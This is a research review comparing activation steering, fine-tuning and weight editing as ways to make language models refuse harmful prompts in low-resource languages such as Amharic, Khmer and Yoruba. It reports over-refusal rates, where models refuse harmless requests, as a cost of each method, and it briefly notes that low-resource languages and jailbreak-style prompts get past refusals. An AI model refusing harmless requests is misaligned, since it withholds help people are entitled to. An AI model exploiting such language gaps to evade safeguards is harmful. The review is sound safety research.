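The released version of AdaSteer also shows why the refusal rate on harmful prompts is a poor measure of success by itself. On Qwen in Amharic, AdaSteer raised that rate from 4.4% to 71.9%, more than twice what Aziz and colleagues' method achieved. It would have ranked first in an experiment that used only harmful prompts, but it also made the model refuse 81.6% of harmless ones.

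### Why Llama needs examples from the target language

A classifier trained only on high-resource languages improved selectivity to 38.6 for Qwen and 75.6 for Gemma, but lowered it from 26.6 to 19.0 for Llama.

The likely reason is that when the classifier labels a harmful prompt harmless, the method removes the refusal direction, which can suppress a refusal the model might have given unaided. Llama's refusal rate on harmful Khmer prompts fell from 44.8% to 25.3% with the high-resource classifier, then rose to 58.2% after Aziz and colleagues added 32 harmful and 32 harmless Khmer examples. A version that left unflagged prompts alone would avoid this risk but lose the reduction in over-refusal that helped Gemma in Yoruba.

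The classifier also transfers least well between languages on Llama. When Aziz and colleagues trained it on one low-resource language and tested it on another, Llama's F1 score was 0.628, compared with 0.804 when both were the same language. Qwen's score fell from 0.843 to 0.792, and Gemma's barely changed, from 0.912 to 0.908. A developer might therefore cover several languages with one set of examples on Gemma, but seems to need a separate set for each language on Llama.

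### The cost to speed and ability

The method slows the models very little. It added 0.7% to Gemma's generation time, 1.8% to Qwen's and 2.2% to Llama's, while the adapted versions of CAST and AdaSteer added between 3% and 14%. The classifier runs once per prompt, and the intervention then changes the activation along one direction at one layer.

Steering's effect on general ability is less certain than the results suggest. Aziz and colleagues tested the models on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the knowledge test, in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Average accuracy did not fall for any model. But the unsteered models scored only 23% to 35%, and guessing among the four options scores about 25%, so the models had little ability on this test for steering to damage. Tests of how well the steered models write in these languages would be more informative.

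The refusal rates also depend on the judge. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen's refusal rates on harmless prompts in Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala were 14 to 18 points higher when the replies were judged by Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, instead of GPT-4o-mini. Comparisons between methods that share a judge are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, though the judge could still bias them if steering changes how replies are worded.

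### What keeps refusals below the high-resource rate

The remaining failures are of the two kinds described earlier, missed harm and pushes that did not work. As shares of all harmful prompts, they were:

| Outcome (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 62.6 | 90.8 | 48.0 |
| Not refused: classifier missed the harm | 12.0 | 8.6 | 25.9 |
| Not refused: push did not work | 25.3 | 0.6 | 26.2 |

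After the push, Gemma refused 99% of the harmful prompts that the classifier caught, Qwen 70% and Llama 61%. If the push worked equally often on the prompts the classifier missed, a perfect classifier would raise the average refusal rate on harmful prompts to about 77%, which is 10 points above the actual rate but still about 11 points below the high-resource rate. Better classification could fix most of Gemma's failures to refuse harmful prompts, but only some of Qwen's and Llama's.

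The IndoSafety results support the same conclusion. The classifier caught almost all of the harmful prompts, so steering only the flagged ones was just 2 to 4 points less effective than steering all of them. Most of the remaining failures for Qwen and Llama were on prompts that had been steered. The classifier missed a smaller share of prompts about specifically Indonesian sensitivities, such as religious and ethnic tensions or regional separatism, but steering failed more often on them, at 39.4% for Qwen and 49.8% for Llama, compared with 27.9% and 37.8% across the whole collection.

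Because λ is so large, these failures seem unlikely to be due to too weak a push. The push may even have been too strong. When Aziz and colleagues gradually increased a fixed push on Qwen, refusals peaked and then fell, and some of the non-refusals here may be garbled replies. If native speakers found that most of them were nonsense, a weaker push might produce more refusals.

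## Whether to fix the gap in training or while the model runs

The best steering method left the refusal rate in low-resource languages about 20 points below the same models' rate in high-resource ones. A developer could instead train the model further until it refuses harmful requests in low-resource languages without steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering, like training the weights, is a form of model adaptation. Steering needs access to the activations every time the model runs, while training needs data and computing time beforehand.

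### The case for steering

Steering needs very little data in the target language. Faruna used none, and Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts per language, with no sample replies. By contrast, *How I Aligned Your Model*, from ETH Zurich, generated more than a million prompts in 44 languages, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 400,000 examples, most of them ordinary instructions, using 128 GPUs.

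Steering is also easy to undo. If it makes a model refuse too many harmless requests in Sinhala, a developer can weaken it for that language without changing the others. Training changes weights that all languages share, and its side effects can be hard to predict. When the ETH team trained Olmo-3-7B, harmful answers to translated requests became rarer in every language except Amharic, where they rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. In Swahili, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%.

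The best argument for steering is that the model often already has the signal it needs to refuse. Steering Gemma-2-9B along a direction from high-resource languages makes it refuse harmful Khmer prompts without teaching it anything new about Khmer. If the model can already recognise harm, retraining it to do so would take a lot of work without fixing the cause of the failure.

### The case for training

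Steering can only use distinctions that a model already makes, whereas training can create new ones. Training can also teach a model to refuse clearly in the user's language, while most of the "refusals" that Faruna read from small steered models expressed confusion about the language. Training also puts the safeguards in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, asked whether such training has to be multilingual. They built RefusEU, a dataset with over 4,000 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They trained models on this data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which here makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. They started with versions of Llama-3.1 whose refusals other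 people had removed, so the new training had to restore them.

The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, larger | 8B, smaller | 70B, larger | 70B, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
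| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's original model | – | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough. After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of requests in the smaller languages, and to 19.8% in Slovenian. Training in all twelve languages cut the average to 0.8%.

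In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, English-only training worked better in the smaller languages than training in all twelve. But the model then often replied in the wrong language. The share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

The experiment also changes the amount of data along with the choice of languages. In the smaller languages, the 70B model's results improve with each increase in the number of training pairs. A run with 34,668 English pairs would show how much of the improvement comes from the other languages.

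Training in all twelve languages hardly affected general knowledge, with average Global MMLU scores falling by 0.3 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one. But every RefusEU pair teaches the model to refuse, and the main results do not show how often it refuses harmless requests. Also, even the smaller European languages have far more text available than Khmer or Yoruba.

### Training on templates in 44 languages

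*How I Aligned Your Model*, published in October 2026, covers more of the languages where models fail most often and measures over-refusal. Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers had a model replace the harmful phrase in each English request with a labelled slot, such as one for an illegal drug, and then translate the template. They filled the slot with a harmful term, a harmless one or something specific to the local culture, and other models checked the result.

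The harmless versions discourage the model from refusing every request that is phrased like a harmful one. The team first fine-tuned models on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs of the models' own replies. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on MultiJail, outside English | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
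| Harmful answers on multilingual HarmBench | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Refusals of matched harmless requests | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Refusals on OR-Bench, a general over-refusal test | 4.6 | 35.7 | 24.8 |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.0 | 65.2 | 63.6 |
| Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 |

The training made the model much safer but less capable. The team suspects that the quality of the general instructions caused some of the loss in mathematics, in which case better data could reduce it. OR-Bench somewhat overstates how often the model refuses harmless prompts, because the team's judge labelled about a fifth of the benchmark's prompts harmful.

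The improvement extended to languages not used in training. Llama's rate of harmful answers to translated requests fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the 43 non-English training languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in 16 unseen languages. Transfer was weaker in some African languages. In Zulu, one of the unseen languages, the rate fell from 26.9% to 6.4% for Llama but only from 12.4% to 9.7% for Apertus-8B, a Swiss model.

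In Yoruba, one of the training languages, Llama's harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 2.4%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 14.7%.

Training can also cover harms that translated English prompts miss. Requests with local names and groups caused failures about as often as generic ones, but less than half of the failures were common to both kinds. Training reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers to the localised requests from 14.0% to 0.7% in the training languages. Steering, by contrast, failed more often than usual on topics that are sensitive specifically in Indonesia.

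### Why Llama's starting figure is only 3.3%

Llama's starting rate on MultiJail was 3.3%, yet on PolyRefuse the same model failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba. One reason for the difference is that MultiJail doesn't include Yoruba. It covers Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

A gap remains when the languages are the same. In Arabic, Korean and Thai, Llama averaged 15.1% on PolyRefuse and 4.1% on MultiJail. The prompts differ, and the two teams counted different kinds of replies. On PolyRefuse, Wang and colleagues counted every reply that was not a refusal, including harmless and incoherent ones, while the ETH team counted only replies that complied in an unsafe way.

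The difference between failing to refuse and giving a harmful answer matters most in languages that a model writes badly. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama failed to refuse 61.4% of harmful prompts in Swahili. On MultiJail, its average rate of harmful answers across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 4.3%, so its rate of harmful answers in Swahili was at most 13%.

The choice of judge matters too. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also tested Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge, and measured an average failure rate of 34.9% over English and four other languages. In English alone, their rate was 14.6%, compared with the ETH team's 1.6%. The ETH team's judge was stricter than two others they tried, so a lenient judge is not an obvious explanation for their lower rate. GPT-4o may have applied a broader definition of failure, or the two teams may have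 generated the replies differently. Either way, we can compare rates before and after training within each study, but we can't compare final rates between the studies.

### Changing a small part of the model

Two methods lie between steering and full retraining. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) change a small set of weights with a single calculation. They first identify "safety neurons", units inside a layer whose activity differs sharply between harmful and harmless prompts.

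Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but the benefit varied. Low-resource languages tended to share fewer safety neurons with English, and Liang and colleagues argue that amplification there mostly strengthens the wrong pattern. They therefore adjust the weights that feed into the neurons, so that a harmful prompt in Bengali produces roughly the activity that its English version would. The adjustment Δ minimises

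|XΔ − D|² + γ|SΔ|² + ε|Δ|²

X contains the neurons' inputs for harmful prompts in the target language, and D is the gap between the neurons' current response and the English one. S contains the inputs for harmless prompts. The first term closes the gap, the second keeps responses to harmless prompts unchanged, and the third keeps the adjustment small. γ and ε set the balance between them. The method also restricts Δ to a few independent patterns of change, and the problem still has an exact solution.

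Editing a neuron's weights can make its response depend on information in its input that previously had no effect, but it can't add information that the input lacks. Suppose a neuron receives two numbers and responds only to the first. A harmful Bengali prompt gives it (1, 2) and a harmless one gives it (1, 0), so its response to both is 1, while the English version of the harmful prompt produces 5. If the edit adds twice the second number to the response, the harmful Bengali prompt also produces 5 and the harmless one still produces 1. But if both Bengali prompts gave the neuron (1, 2), no edit to its weights could separate them.

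Liang and colleagues compared their edit with MPO, a form of preference training that uses the model's behaviour in English as a guide for other languages. These are the numbers of unsafe replies to 313 harmful prompts:

| Model and language | Original | Weight edit | MPO training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
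| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

On average, training worked better than the edit on all five Qwen models but worse on both Llama models, although the edit made the Llama models slightly less safe in Hebrew. Using both worked best on all seven models. Liang and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of mathematics and general knowledge, which would not reveal over-refusal.

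Miao and colleagues train a small part of the model instead. They look for neurons that contribute to refusals but matter little for ordinary replies. They then link these neurons into pathways, connecting those in neighbouring layers that influence each other or tend to be active together. Some pathways are shared between English and other languages. The team trains only the weights on the English pathways, using harmful requests and safe replies in English and in translation.

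Updating 0.71% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights in this way cut its average rate on MultiJail from 34.9% to 4.6%, with little change in mathematics or general knowledge. The method also transferred to languages left out of training. When the team trained Gemma-2-9B without each of five languages in turn, the average rate in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

The importance of the pathways is less clear. In a separate comparison, training randomly chosen pathways cut Llama's rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, and training the same number of selected ones cut it to 5.0%, so most of the benefit came from the training data. In Qwen3-8B, training random pathways cut the rate only from 28.1% to 26.9%, while training the selected ones cut it to 8.3%.

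### How much signal steering needs

The choice between steering and training depends largely on whether the model already represents harm in the language well enough. The threshold model from earlier gives a rough answer. Suppose a developer accepts refusals of 5% of harmless prompts and pushes every prompt equally. The largest share of harmful prompts that the model can then refuse is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.64)

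where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With an AUC of 0.99, the model can refuse 95% of harmful prompts. With 0.95 it can refuse 75%, and with 0.85 only 43%. An AUC of 0.85 is therefore too low for good steering along a single direction. Using several directions to decide which prompts to steer can help, as it did for Aziz and colleagues, but only if they contain extra information about harm.

Training can raise the AUC, so it does not have this limit. But successful training does not prove that the signal was missing. In RefusEU, 2,889 English pairs were enough to restore most refusals in the 8B model's other eleven languages. So little data, all of it in English, is unlikely to have taught the model to recognize harmful requests in Latvian. The training probably reconnected knowledge the model already had to refusal.

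### Who can make the change

A company that runs a closed model can steer it, but customers who only receive its replies cannot. Users of an open model can read and change its activations, but they must include the steering code in every system that runs the model. Anyone who copies the weights without the code gets the unsteered version.

Developers without access to the activations can filter requests before they reach the model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, cites evidence that translating a request before classifying it usually works better in low-resource languages than using a multilingual classifier. But as Liang and colleagues point out, translation can lose the harmful meaning, and it adds a step to every request.

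### What happens after more fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new task or market, and this can weaken its safeguards even when the new data is harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined 357 versions of six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages, then tested them in English and in the fine-tuning language.

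After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. But fine-tuning it in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful English prompts. A developer who checked only the English results could have concluded that the model had become safer.

Hawkins and colleagues also computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English shifted this difference the most but often left compliance close to its original level, so the size of the shift poorly predicts the change in behaviour. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction also drifts during ordinary instruction tuning, especially in the early stages.

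A direction computed before fine-tuning may no longer fit the model afterwards, so steering along it may have less effect than intended. The refusal threshold and the classifier's cut-off may have shifted too. A developer can recompute all of these from a few hundred prompts, whereas repairing safety training that fine-tuning has weakened takes another training run.

Building the steering into the weights does not avoid the problem. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five models to write shorter replies, then fine-tuned them on general instructions. Three models kept the full effect, Qwen3-14B kept 29% of it, and SOLAR-10.7B lost it completely. The edit remained almost intact in the weights, so only testing the replies would have revealed the loss.

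Their edit multiplies the part of the activation along a direction instead of adding a fixed amount to it, so it cannot create a signal that is absent. If harmful prompts have negative scores along that direction, as Oppong and colleagues found for Swahili in a Llama model, multiplying the scores would move those prompts further from refusal.

### Robustness

If many languages share a refusal direction, anything that disrupts it can weaken refusals in all of them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gives a model several refusal directions, so that it depends less on any one of them. Each of the three finished models examined had four to six directions that, when added alone, could make it refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. Steering along a single direction does not give a model these backup directions.

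There is also stronger evidence that training protects against jailbreaks than that steering does. The ETH team embedded localised harmful requests in prompts designed to get around safeguards. Llama gave harmful answers to 24.6% of them before training and 0.5% afterwards. The training data included requests disguised in similar ways, so the model may do worse against unfamiliar tricks. Aziz and colleagues tested steering mainly on plain requests. Their approach might still work against some jailbreaks, because Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal can stay high when the refusal signal falls.

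### Diagnose first, then repair

These methods address different failures, so a developer should find out what is wrong in each language before choosing one. The starting refusal rate alone is not enough to identify the failure, as Qwen's improvement in Igala showed.

The first check is whether the model can answer harmless questions coherently in the language, and whether its unrefused replies to harmful ones contain real help. If it can, the developer should run the test described earlier, which uses matched prompts to compare the AUC of the scores with the effect of increasingly strong steering. The results suggest different repairs:

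| Result | Likely problem | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent replies even to harmless questions | The model barely knows the language | More general training in the language; until then, a filter that translates requests |
| High AUC, and steering separates the two kinds of prompt | Harmful prompts fall short of the refusal region | Conditional steering |
| High AUC, but steering does not separate them | Refusal does not follow the harm score | Training on refusals in the language, possibly limited to shared pathways |
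| Low AUC at every layer | The model does not distinguish harm clearly | Training on matched harmful and harmless prompts |

How high the AUC needs to be depends on how much over-refusal the developer will accept. If the limit is 5%, a reasonable target under the threshold model is about 0.99. The developer can also use steering as a temporary fix while preparing better training data. After any later fine-tuning, the developer should repeat the tests in every language the model serves.

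This rule is based on separate studies with different models, prompts and judges. Nobody has yet compared steering and training under the same conditions. Liang and colleagues come closest, but they compared training to a permanent weight edit rather than to steering.

A fair trial would test one model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, in languages with different problems, for example Korean, Swahili, Amharic and Zulu. One group of copies of the model would receive conditional steering based on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts per language. A second group would be trained on the same 64 prompts with suitable replies, and a third would receive full multilingual safety training. Further groups would receive the weight edit or a combination of training and steering.

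Native speakers would judge all the replies without knowing which method produced them. They would record whether each reply gave harmful help, whether it refused a harmless request, and how well it was written. The researchers would then fine-tune every model on the same harmless data and repeat the tests, once with the old steering direction and once with a new one. If training on 64 prompts worked as well as steering, steering would lose much of its advantage of needing less data. If steering matched full training in the languages with a high AUC, developers would have little reason to retrain a model for those languages.
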